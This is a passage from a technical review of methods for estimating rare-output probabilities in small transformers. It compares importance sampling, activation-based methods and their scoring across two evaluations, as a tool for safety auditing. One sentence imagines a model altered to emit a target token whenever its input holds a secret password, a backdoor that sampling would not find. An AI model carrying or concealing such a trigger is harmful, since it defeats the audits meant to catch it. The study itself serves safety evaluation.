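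Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse a simple case in which X is standard normal and the event is X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ. The proposal q shifts the mean to γ, so it covers only the upper tail. They prove that for any k between 0 and 3 the squared relative error grows exponentially with γ, while in runs of moderate length the estimate settles near the probability of the upper tail alone and the apparent error stays small.

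The harm depends on k. With γ = 5 and k = 1, the two tails are equally likely, and a typical estimate is half of P. With k = 2, the lower tail has probability 8 × 10^-24, so leaving it out makes no practical difference. Yet the second moment is about 21,000, while P² is about 8 × 10^-14. So neither a large estimator variance nor a small sample variance is enough to tell whether typical runs are accurate.

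### How many samples would be enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of roughly exp(KL(q*‖q)) samples avoids this problem with the variance because it concerns typical accuracy. The KL divergence is the average of log(w(x)/P) over inputs drawn from q*, and the rule works when these logarithms cluster around their average. In the two-route example they don't. They average 0.8 for the "a" hits, 29.9 for the "b" hits and 15.3 overall. The rule therefore gives exp(15.3), or 4.5 million, samples, but only about one in 40,000 runs of that length would contain a "b" hit. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the rule, which includes an error term for spread-out logarithms. In this example that term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing at 4.5 million samples.

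*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with an exact condition. Over a sequence of problems, for example with ever rarer events, the ratio of the estimate to P approaches 1 exactly when w(x)/(nP) approaches 0 for inputs x drawn from q*. So n must become much larger than w(x)/P across almost all of the failure region, with each part weighted by how much it contributes to P. An average over the whole region isn't enough. The condition describes a limit, but as a rough guide, the two-route example needs far more than 10^13 samples, because w(x)/P is around 10^13 for a typical "b" hit.

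An ever larger expected number of hits is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. In the two-route example, 60% of all draws are hits, yet the estimate is still inaccurate.

Even the proposal closest to q* in KL divergence can have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues study the event that a normal variable exceeds a very high threshold. The normal proposal closest to q* has a KL divergence that implies only one or two samples are needed, and they prove that the estimate is consistent for any growing number of samples. But this proposal is so narrow that it gives too little probability to values far above the threshold, so the variance is infinite. They conjecture that naive sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples to converge.

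Users cannot rely on any of these conditions to decide when to stop, because checking them requires knowing the weights across the whole failure region, including the parts nobody has found.

### Mixing proposals

A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction of the inputs from p itself. If that fraction is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, as in the mixture of p and q for estimating Z. The second moment is then at most 10P, so the variance can never be much more than ten times that of naive sampling.

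The table compares proposals for the two-route example.

| Proposal distribution | Second moment | Draws for 10% error | Typical estimate from 65,536 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (naive sampling) | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 860 million | 0 |
| Tilt towards "a" | 0.27 | 2 × 10^15 | half of P |
| 90% tilt towards "a", 10% p | 5.8 × 10^-7 | 4.3 billion | half of P |
| 50% tilt towards "a", 50% tilt towards "b" | 6.6 × 10^-14 | 386 | within about 1% of P |

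The defensive mixture removes the enormous variance, but it doesn't make the missed route any easier to find, so a typical run's estimate is still off by half. Only about 6,550 of the draws come from p, and the chance that at least one of them is a "b" hit is about 0.04%.

A mixture with one tilt for each route solves the problem. It needs 386 draws, the same as the original example with one route. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) also used mixtures of tilted distributions to deal with the failures that Glasserman and Wang had found. Mixtures can also make up for the independence between positions in ITGIS. A mixture of 1,000 independent-token proposals, one for each token, would handle the earlier example with three matching tokens.

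But each extra component takes draws away from the others. If only one component of a 64-component mixture leads to hits, the mixture needs roughly 64 times as many draws as that component would alone. In the two-dimensional experiment by Arief and colleagues, one method built a 64-component mixture for an event with two routes, and its relative error for the rarest event was over 500%. Their main method, which found the right two components, had a relative error of about 40%.

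### Looking for other routes

Building such a mixture requires knowing the routes, and running ITGIS several times with different random seeds may reveal them. In the two-route example, each run is equally likely to settle on "a" or "b", so five runs all settle on the same letter one time in sixteen. But every run returns about 5.8 × 10^-8, half of P, whichever letter it settles on. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, and comparing the inputs that the runs found is more informative.

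The 32 walks of MHIS also provide several starting points, but if only one start in 100 leads to a particular route, 32 starts miss it 72% of the time. A route that is hard to find from ordinary inputs may still hold a large share of P.

A hit from any other source can directly test an ITGIS proposal, because one can compute p(x)/q(x) for it without drawing it from q. An input with twelve "b"s and no "a"s has a weight of 11 million under the tilt towards "a", whereas the hits in a typical run have weights of at most 3 × 10^-7. A single known "b" hit would therefore reveal the problem that all the checks on the sample missed. Such hits could come from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if one can compute the weights. A proposal that passes the test may still miss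 parts of the failure region that no search has found.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on P. They collect hits and misses, learn a region that is certain to contain every hit, and then estimate the probability of that region. Errors in the learned region can make the bound too high but never too low. To guarantee that the region contains every hit, they assume that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that any point more extreme than a hit in every coordinate is also a hit. It follows that any point less extreme than a miss in every coordinate is also a miss.

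The two-route example satisfies this assumption if each input is described by how many "a"s and "b"s it contains. Suppose an input with eleven "a"s and nine "b"s and another with nine "a"s and eleven "b"s are both tested and both miss. Together they rule out every input except those with at least twelve of one letter and those with exactly ten of each. Inputs with exactly ten of each have a total probability of 2 × 10^-15, so these two misses bound P almost exactly.

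Arief and colleagues also applied their method to simulated crashes between an automated car and the vehicle ahead. In that setting, it is plausible that if some behaviour by the other driver is dangerous, more extreme behaviour is too. For language models, there is no known way to rank tokens so that moving up the ranking always preserves the output, and replacing one word can turn a hit into a miss. Without such a ranking, we can't use the observed misses to prove that untested inputs would also miss.

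Dividing a raw ITGIS estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on P, however bad the proposals were. This works because the estimate is never negative and its expected value is P, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20P in at most 5% of runs. In the two-route example, a typical run would give a lower bound of 2.9 × 10^-9. Importance sampling therefore gives much stronger evidence that an output is not extremely rare than that it is. This bound doesn't apply to MHIS, whose estimate is biased, or to ITGIS estimates after calibration.

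### A model that outputs a hash

Any search for missed parts of the failure region assumes that someone can find an input there. Wu and Hilton describe a model for which this is infeasible because it outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Changing the input slightly produces an apparently unrelated hash, and finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible. Near misses provide no clues about where to tilt the proposal, so importance sampling would return zero.

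Yet the probability is easy to guess. If the output behaves like 256 fair coin flips, any particular hash has a probability of 2^-256, or about 9 × 10^-78. If each of 33 positions holds one of 48,262 equally likely tokens, there are about 2^513 inputs, or roughly 2^257 for each hash, so the guess should be accurate to more than 30 digits.

The guess is less useful when there are fewer inputs than hashes. If each position held one of sixteen characters, there would be only 2^132 inputs, and nearly every hash would have a true probability of exactly 0. The guess of 2^-256 would then be right only as an average over all hashes.

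The problem also arises when hits are less rare. If the model output only the first 24 bits of the hash, P would be 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8, which is within the range that Wu and Hilton tested. Someone could find a hit by trying about 17 million inputs, but a run of 65,536 samples would return an estimate of zero 255 times out of 256, even though guessing 2^-24 requires no samples.

The guess works because it uses how the function works rather than examples of hits. The Alignment Research Center is interested in extending this idea to neural networks. Its activation extrapolation methods fit a probability distribution to a model's internal values or logits on ordinary inputs, then extrapolate to the rare output. They can give a positive estimate without finding a hit, but they depend on assumptions that may be false. If someone had altered the hashing model to output the target token whenever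 the input contained a secret password, the coin-flip argument would not account for those inputs, and a search with no hint of the password would not find them.

### What an estimate of zero means

A zero estimate means only that no sampled input was a hit. Beh and colleagues note that n independent draws with hit rate H all miss with probability (1 − H)^n. In naive sampling, H equals P, so a zero from 65,536 draws gives the earlier bound of 4.6 × 10^-5 on P. In importance sampling, the same bound applies only to H, the hit rate under q, which may be far lower than P. In the two-route example, a tilt that raised the probability of an irrelevant token "c" from 0.1 to 0.6 would make hits about 11,000 times rarer under q than under p.

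A zero from ITGIS can therefore be weaker evidence that P is small than a zero from the same number of naive samples. Only its first 256 inputs are sure to come from p, and if none of them is a hit, P is probably below 1.2%. A tighter bound requires knowing something about how the later proposals cover the failure region. A zero from MHIS doesn't even give a reliable bound on H, because 65,536 recorded inputs from slowly mixing walks may give only as much information as a handful of independent draws.

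An estimate of zero also doesn't distinguish outputs that never occur from outputs that the sampler can't find. A token that no input produces has P = 0, the 24-bit hash has P = 6 × 10^-8, and the "New York" example has P = 10^-4. A search for either of the first two returns zero, and so does a single walk that never finds the phrase in the "New York" example.

If the method is unbiased, frequent zeros also mean that its positive estimates are too high on average. For example, if nine in ten ITGIS runs return zero, the positive estimates must average ten times P.

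## How accurate were the two methods on small transformers?

Wu and Hilton tested ITGIS and MHIS on models small enough that they could find the true probabilities by brute-force sampling. On average, both methods were clearly more accurate than naive sampling, but a typical estimate was still wrong by a factor of five or more. ITGIS did better on the shallowest model and MHIS on the deepest.

### The test

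The three models have one, two and four layers. Each layer moves information between token positions once, then processes it further at each position. All three models were trained on the same web text and code.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions for each model: the hexadecimal strings, the "A for … R for …" pattern, English words, Spanish words, CamelCase names from program code, Python code that ends in a colon, Python code that starts with "if", and strings of capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". They developed the methods on four of these distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

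That makes 24 settings, each with one model and one distribution. In each setting, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5, according to the reference values from 2^32 inputs. For the hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens fell in this range in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, so the test covers about 5,900 targets in total.

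Those reference values are imprecise for the rarest targets, but this hardly affects the averages because the methods' errors are much larger, often a factor of ten.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

Squared error would be a poor way to score such estimates. Suppose one target has P = 10^-5 and an estimate of 9 × 10^-6, while another has P = 10^-9 and an estimate of 10^-6. Both estimates are off by about 10^-6, so their squared errors are nearly equal, although the first is 10% too low and the second is a thousand times too high.

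Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

It is zero when the estimate is exact and positive otherwise. Underestimates cost more than overestimates by the same factor.

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.19 | 0.31 |
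| 10 times | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 5.9 | 992 |

For large errors, the Itakura–Saito loss grows in direct proportion to the size of an underestimate but only with the logarithm of an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu show that this loss belongs to the same family as squared error, and prove that the gap between the penalties for the two kinds of error widens as the errors grow. This asymmetry suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but a few severe underestimates can dominate the average loss.

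The loss is a proper scoring rule, which here means that someone unsure of P minimizes their expected loss by reporting P's expected value. The expected loss is E[P]/P̂ + ln P̂ plus terms that don't contain P̂, and its derivative is zero only when P̂ = E[P]. If P is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-8, the best report is about 5 × 10^-7, not the logarithmic midpoint of 10^-7.

(The Alignment Research Center's summary of the experiment has the ratio upside down, which would make overestimates the more expensive mistake. The formula above follows the paper.)

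### The calibration fit

A single zero estimate makes the average loss infinite. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every raw estimate x with

a·x^c + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. The constant b turns zeros into a positive number. The factor a corrects a method whose estimates are always too high or too low by the same factor, and the exponent c corrects one whose estimates are too spread out or too bunched together. For example, if a method returns 10^-6 for a target where this is correct and 10^-10 for a target with P = 10^-8, then c = 1/2, a = 0.001 and b = 0 correct both.

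Wu and Hilton fitted a, b and c separately for each method in each setting. To avoid rewarding overfitting, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each target with values fitted only to the other targets in that setting. The fit still requires many targets with known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that these probabilities would be unavailable in a real application, where the goal is to estimate them.

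The fit also makes zero estimates look much less harmful than they are. Suppose the targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and a method gives the exact answer above 10^-7 but returns zero below it. The method fails on half of the targets, but with b at about 2 × 10^-8, its average loss would be only about 0.4, far lower than any average in the experiment.

A method that returned zero for every target would end up with the same number, b, for all of them. Naive sampling with 65,536 random inputs rarely finds a hit in this range, so Wu and Hilton used the best constant guess in its place. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, Hilton (2025) also described naive sampling as basically just guessing a constant.

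Using a constant in place of naive sampling slightly understates how well naive sampling would perform, but the difference is much smaller than the gains of ITGIS and MHIS. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, the best constant is the average P of the targets. For evenly spaced targets, this is about 1.1 × 10^-6 and gives an average loss of 2.39. The constants in the experiment scored slightly worse, between 2.49 and 2.62. Naive sampling would get at least one hit on about 6% of evenly spaced targets, mostly those above 10^-6, and this information would lower the loss by about 0.14.

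### Average losses

Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't search for inputs that produce the target token. The best of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output, from which the model computes its logits. It splits each activation vector into two parts, one along a direction chosen for the target token and one containing everything else. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations. Its estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

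The table gives each method's Itakura–Saito loss, averaged over the eight input distributions.

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.49 |
| 2 layers | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| 4 layers | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 2.62 |

A method would average 1.48 if its estimates were all 11 times too high, or all 3.8 times too low. It would average 2.62 if they were all 36 times too high, or all 5.3 times too low.

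ITGIS gets steadily worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS shows no clear trend. MHIS therefore does better on the 4-layer model mainly because of the decline in ITGIS. On the 2-layer model, the gap of 0.05 is too small to show which method is better. Underestimating a single target a hundredfold in one of the eight distributions would add about that much to the average.

Either ITGIS or MHIS had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 settings. The exception was Spanish text on the 1-layer model, where QLD had the lowest loss. A simpler method related to QLD fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. It was barely better than the constant.

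QLD's figures probably understate its accuracy a little. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code, in the step that chooses the direction for the target token, and report that QLD does better with the bug fixed. The researchers had no obvious motive to favour the sampling methods, though, because the Alignment Research Center is more interested in methods like QLD. It did not try more advanced samplers for that reason, but Hilton did say that the team put a lot of effort into making the sampling methods work well.

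### How far off is a typical estimate?

To check their choice of loss, Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared difference between the natural logarithms of the estimate and of P. This score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Taking the square root of its average and then the exponential gives the typical factor by which an estimate is off. The factors for the 4-layer model are below.

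| Method | Average squared log error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 2.81 | 5.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.04 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 4.98 | 9.3 |
| Best constant | 6.98 | 14 |

The constant's error factor of 14 comes almost entirely from the range of the targets. If the targets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the best constant would have an average squared error of (ln 10⁴)²/12, or 7.07. MHIS removes about 60% of this spread and ITGIS about 42%.

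If MHIS gives an estimate of 10^-7, the true value could easily lie between 2 × 10^-8 and 5 × 10^-7. At a billion inputs a day, that range means 20 to 500 failures daily. This is accurate enough to distinguish a daily problem from one that would take years to appear, but not to check whether a model meets a precise limit. The error factors are root-mean-square values, which a minority of very bad estimates can push up, so the error on most targets may be smaller.

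### The cost of a separate run for each target

The budget of 65,536 model calls doesn't include all the computation that ITGIS and MHIS need. Both require a backward pass for every input, which usually takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, and burn-in increases the number of inputs for MHIS by half. The larger difference is that ITGIS and MHIS must start again for each target token, whereas naive sampling and QLD can use the same inputs for all of them.

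On the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured 72 seconds per target for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and 1.33 for QLD, not counting the inputs that QLD shares between targets. For 256 targets, this comes to about five hours for ITGIS, nine hours for MHIS and six minutes for QLD.

This affects the comparison with naive sampling, because someone who wants estimates for several targets could use all the computation on one large random sample. The table shows how well naive sampling would then do with the same total computation as a separate ITGIS run for each target. The assumptions are that the targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, and that the calibration fit replaces zeros with the best constant.

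| Targets wanted | Naive samples for the same computation | Expected loss of naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 980,000 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 million | 1.0 |
| 256 | 50 million | 0.25 |

The actual figures would probably be a little higher, since the constants in the experiment also scored slightly worse than they would have with evenly spaced targets. Even so, naive sampling should beat both methods for ten targets from the same model and distribution, and it wins by a wide margin for all 256. The experiment therefore supports using ITGIS and MHIS to estimate a few chosen targets, but not to survey hundreds of them in this range.

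The advantage of a shared random sample disappears, though, for a developer worried about only one catastrophic output. It also disappears for much rarer outputs. At P = 10^-12, a sample of 50 million inputs would contain a hit about once in 20,000 attempts. But the experiment has no targets below 10^-9, so we can't tell from it whether ITGIS or MHIS would do better than random sampling there.

### Differences between input distributions

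The averages hide large differences between the eight distributions. When an audience member asked about the spread, Hilton said some distributions may simply be much harder than others.

MHIS had its clearest win on the "A for … R for …" pattern with the 4-layer model, where its loss was 0.55 and ITGIS's was 2.30. A method would get a loss of 0.55 if all its estimates were 3.6 times too high, and 2.30 if they were all 26 times too high. This pattern accounts for half of MHIS's lead on the 4-layer model. The average gap in loss is 0.44 over all eight distributions and about 0.25 over the other seven.

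Interactions between tokens plausibly matter in this pattern. Only ten of its 29 positions vary, and a model that has learned the pattern should predict the next word from the last letter and the earlier words together. Having few free positions also makes the search easier for the walk that MHIS uses, so the method's low loss may not come from interactions alone.

ITGIS was more accurate than MHIS on Spanish text. It also did better on all three models when Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without the calibration fit. A random sequence of Spanish words contains no pattern to complete, so perhaps each word affects the target logit more or less separately, but nobody has checked this.

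For hexadecimal strings, neither method had a much lower Itakura–Saito loss than the constant on the 4-layer model. MHIS did better on the shallower models, with losses of 1.40 for one layer and 1.50 for two. On the 4-layer model, MHIS still had a much lower squared log error than the constant (3.16 against 7.56), so its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 6 instead of 16.

The two scores can disagree because the Itakura–Saito loss weights severe underestimates so heavily. This setting has only 135 targets, so one estimate that is a hundred times too low adds 0.7 to the average Itakura–Saito loss but only 0.16 to the average squared log error. A few such targets could cancel the gains on all the others. They could also force the fit to use a large b, which protects against underestimates but makes the rarest targets harder to tell apart. Whether MHIS does well on these strings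 therefore depends on how much worse one considers underestimates than overestimates.

### Do interactions between tokens explain the ranking?

Wu and Hilton believe that MHIS overtakes ITGIS because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and are more likely to have complex behaviours that depend on interactions between tokens. This fits how ITGIS works, since it can't favour particular combinations of tokens. Combinations should matter more in models with more layers, because each added layer works on information that earlier layers have already mixed.

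But they offer this as a belief, and the experiment didn't test it directly. They didn't measure how far any model's target logit departs from a sum of separate contributions, or look for combinations in the inputs that MHIS found and ITGIS missed. They also tested only one model of each depth, so the trend rests on three points. The targets differ between models too, because a token that is rare in one may be common in another.

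The two methods differ in more than their treatment of interactions, since MHIS also draws dependent samples, has to estimate Z and mostly runs at higher temperatures. One could isolate the effect of interactions by taking the inputs that MHIS recorded, counting how often each token occurs at each position, and using these frequencies, mixed with a little of p, as an independent-token proposal. If interactions explain the difference in accuracy, this proposal should do about as well as MHIS on the 1-layer model and much worse on the 4-layer model.

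Interactions can explain why ITGIS falls behind on deeper models, but not why MHIS loses on the 1-layer model or on Spanish text. If the logit were exactly additive, the two methods would have the same proposal at the same temperature, and MHIS should do no worse. Its deficit must have another cause, and the most likely causes are slow mixing and the harmonic mean estimate of Z. Both are problems with how MHIS samples from its proposal and weights the results, so a better sampler might keep its advantage on deep models without the losses on shallow ones.

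## Does the advantage survive when zero estimates count against a method?

ITGIS and MHIS lose their lead over QLD when the raw estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton scored estimates only after the calibration fit, which replaces each raw estimate x with ax^c + b and so turns every zero into the same positive value, b. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the methods often returned 0, and these zeros appear as a horizontal line in Wu and Hilton's plots of the fitted estimates.

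The value of b comes from the true probabilities of other targets in the same setting. These all lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so a constant from the middle of that range is a reasonable guess for any zero. A real user has no such range. If the fit turns zeros into 2 × 10^-8, a token with P = 10^-15 gets the same estimate as a token that no input produces.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

In 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without the fit. They used the same three models and eight input distributions, and ran ITGIS and MHIS at the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had chosen. To score the zeros, they devised the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

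loss = P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = P̂.

The integral adds up a penalty at every value t between the true probability P and the estimate. The penalty is the distance from t to P, divided by (t + ε)^α, which gives more weight to values near zero. A larger α therefore penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss for a tenfold error about the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. The small positive constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Like that loss, it is a proper scoring rule.

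At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost almost the same. Leaving out ε, the formula simplifies to

loss = 2 · (√(P̂/P) + √(P/P̂) − 2).

The penalty is 3.0 for an estimate that is off by a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100, and 59 for a factor of 1,000.

Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Like QLD, it works with the model's activations just before the output, and fits a probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs. It starts with 2,000 of these activations, keeps the 40% for which the target logit is closest to being the largest, and copies these to get back to 2,000. It then changes them at random, following the fitted distribution but never letting one fall below the cutoff, and repeats this with higher cutoffs until the target logit is the largest. The estimate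 is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so a probability of 10^-7 takes about 18 rounds.

### The order reverses

The table gives the average losses at α = 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

In Wu and Hilton's evaluation, ITGIS or MHIS had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 settings. When zero estimates count against a method, QLD beat both in 22. The exceptions were the "A for … R for …" pattern on the 1-layer and 2-layer models, where ITGIS beat QLD. On the 2-layer model, ITGIS also did slightly better than GA-AMLS.

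One of the earlier findings holds up. Of the two sampling methods, ITGIS is better on the 1-layer model and MHIS is better on the 4-layer model, with almost no difference on the 2-layer model.

The winning methods aren't accurate either. A method would get QLD's averages if all its estimates were between 650 and 1,300 times too high. Guessing 10^-7 for every target would do better than all four methods, because that guess is never off by more than a factor of 100, which keeps its loss below about 16. If the targets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, its average loss would be 4.6. The guess relies on knowing that every P lies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which also made the calibration fit so effective. Since a few extreme errors can dominate an average, many of the methods' individual estimates may be much better than the guess.

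### The price of a zero

For a zero estimate, the loss at α = 1.5 is roughly 2√(P/ε) − 4, so it grows as ε shrinks. Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.5 × 10^-12. The table shows this loss at that value and at one 100 times larger.

| True probability P | Loss with ε = 3.5 × 10^-12 | Loss with ε = 3.5 × 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 30 | 1.1 |
| 10^-7 | 334 | 30 |
| 10^-5 | 3,377 | 334 |

They chose ε small enough that it would change the loss by at most 5% for errors of up to a factor of ten. That is a sensible way to keep the loss comparable across the range, but it doesn't account for how much harm a zero estimate does in practice. With the larger ε, a method that returned zero for every target would average about 70, close to QLD's 67 on the 1-layer model.

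Parulekar and Liu checked this by varying ε over four orders of magnitude. GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models at every value. The losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking among the methods changed at the largest values. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on one exact value of ε, though the size of the gap varies with ε.

### Where the sampling methods fail

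Parulekar and Liu say that ITGIS and MHIS frequently return zero for the rarest targets, but they don't give a count. Those zeros alone can't explain the average losses, because zeros on the rarest targets add the least loss. Suppose the targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a method returns zero for everything below 10^-7 and the exact answer above. Its average loss would be 64. If it returned zero for everything below 10^-6, the average would be about 220, which is what ITGIS scored on the 1-layer model. MHIS scored at least 380 on every model, so it must also have failed badly on some targets above 10^-6, unless a few enormous overestimates raised its average. The failures may not all be exact zeros, since an estimate far below ε adds almost as much loss as a zero.

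By the same arithmetic, a method that always returned zero would average roughly 600 to 700, depending on how the targets are spread over the range. Naive sampling with 65,536 inputs would average roughly 500 to 600, because it sometimes finds a hit for the most common targets. ITGIS is far below naive sampling on the 1-layer model, but its 707 on the 4-layer model is no better than always returning zero. MHIS improves on naive sampling most clearly on the 4-layer model and only slightly on the other two. So without the fit, even the advantage over naive sampling is in doubt for some models.

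Wu and Hilton chose the temperatures for their own evaluation, and retuning them to weaken the tilt might produce fewer extreme underestimates. The comparison with QLD also mixes two changes, because Parulekar and Liu both fixed the bug in QLD's code and dropped the fit. The bug fix accounts for some of QLD's improvement, but it doesn't affect the losses of ITGIS and MHIS, which are poor even compared with a constant guess.

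### When underestimates cost more

At α = 2, where the loss is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD has a lower average loss than GA-AMLS on all three models, with 7.9, 2,017 and 857 against 670, about 20,500 and 4,547. ITGIS and MHIS have losses between 84,000 and 538,000.

QLD does well here because it tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes lightly. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general, but values between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. The setting at which GA-AMLS looks best is therefore outside the range they recommend for the most serious uses. But a method that exaggerates every risk a thousandfold would be of limited use to an auditor deciding which risks to investigate.

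### Estimates from a model of the activations

QLD and GA-AMLS don't have to find an input that produces the target token, so they avoid the zero estimates that ITGIS and MHIS can give. They estimate the token's probability under an artificial distribution of activations, whereas P is its probability under the input distribution p. QLD builds its distribution by recombining parts of real activations as if the parts were independent, and GA-AMLS describes the activations with a formula. With either method, an activation that produces the target token may not correspond to any sequence of input tokens.

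This could make them return a positive estimate for an output that never occurs. Neither evaluation would detect the problem, because every target in the benchmark appeared at least a few times in the reference sample of 2^32 inputs. The benchmark therefore has no cases where zero is the right answer, which favours methods that never return zero.

More computation doesn't remove this kind of error. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows, whereas ITGIS eventually approaches P, however slowly. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Within a setting, repeated estimates for one target typically differed by a factor of at most about 1.3, but the errors varied between targets by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. Close agreement between runs therefore isn't evidence that GA-AMLS is accurate.

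The distribution that GA-AMLS fits to the activations matters a lot on the hexadecimal strings. With the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 on these strings, compared with 66 for QLD, and this one input distribution is why the two methods nearly tie on that model. GA-AMLS first rescales the activations so that they vary about equally in all directions. It then treats each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, a bell curve that gives more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much more.

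Parulekar and Liu tried several settings on 12 hexadecimal targets and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. They found one with their usual five degrees of freedom, six with ten degrees of freedom, and eleven with a normal distribution. They found none with three degrees of freedom, or with a version in which extreme values tend to occur in several coordinates at once. The random moves seemed to explore the fitted distribution properly, so the distribution itself is probably the cause. A user who didn't know P would have trouble telling which version's estimates to trust.

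### Noise in the reference values

At P = 10^-9, the benchmark's reference values are based on only about four hits and have a relative error of about 48%. This noise can't explain why ITGIS and MHIS fell behind, because even with a reference value off by 48%, an exact estimate would have a loss of only 0.1 to 0.2 at α = 1.5. The noise matters more for the close comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD, so Parulekar and Liu repeated it using only targets with at least 20 or at least 50 hits in the reference sample. GA-AMLS then no longer beat QLD consistently, especially on the 2-layer model.

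But dropping the noisiest targets also drops the rarest ones, where QLD overestimates most. Splitting the targets by their number of reference hits separates the two effects better. The table shows the losses at α = 1.5 for two of these groups.

| Model | Method | 50 to 200 reference hits (P around 10^-8) | At least 2,000 hits (P above about 5 × 10^-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | QLD | 73 | 14 |
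| 1 layer | GA-AMLS | 16 | 13 |
| 2 layers | QLD | 51 | 15 |
| 2 layers | GA-AMLS | 21 | 89 |
| 4 layers | QLD | 45 | 10 |
| 4 layers | GA-AMLS | 12 | 31 |

In the first group, the reference values are accurate to within about 14% and GA-AMLS is still clearly ahead on every model, so its advantage on rare targets is real. QLD is the better choice for the most common targets on the two deeper models.

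### Run times

GA-AMLS is the slowest of the four methods. On the 2-layer model it took 408 seconds per target, about 300 times as long as QLD. Across the three models, Parulekar and Liu report that it is roughly three to seven times slower than the two sampling methods. These times exclude the time spent running ordinary inputs, which GA-AMLS and QLD do once and reuse for every target.

GA-AMLS needs no backward passes through the whole model, and it repeats only the last step, from the final activations to the logits. But with 2,000 activations, 900 moves per round and 18 rounds, it evaluates that step about 32 million times for a target with P = 10^-7.

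As with ITGIS, this makes GA-AMLS a poor way to estimate many targets in this range. At 408 seconds each, 256 targets would take 29 hours. If a forward pass takes a third of the time that ITGIS spends on each input, naive sampling could process about 280 million inputs in that time and use the same inputs for every target. Even with every zero counted in full, its average loss would be about 5 for evenly spaced targets. GA-AMLS averaged 51 on that model.

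### Why both evaluations can be right

A hypothetical method that gave the exact answer for targets above 10^-7 and returned zero below would have an Itakura–Saito loss of about 0.4 after the calibration fit. The fit would completely correct a second method whose estimates were always exactly 1,000 times too high. Both would therefore beat every real method in Wu and Hilton's experiment. Scored without the fit at α = 1.5, the first would average 64 and the second 59, about as badly as QLD.

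Wu and Hilton's evaluation measures how well P can be predicted from a method's output once the relationship between outputs and true probabilities in that setting is known. Parulekar and Liu's measures the error from taking the output at face value. ITGIS and MHIS can do well on Wu and Hilton's evaluation and badly on Parulekar and Liu's if their estimates are informative when positive but often zero or far too low. For example, a method might consistently return 10^-15 when P is 10^-8 and 10^-12 when P is 10^-6. The exponent c in the fit could correct much of this, but the SPB loss penalizes both estimates almost as much as zeros.

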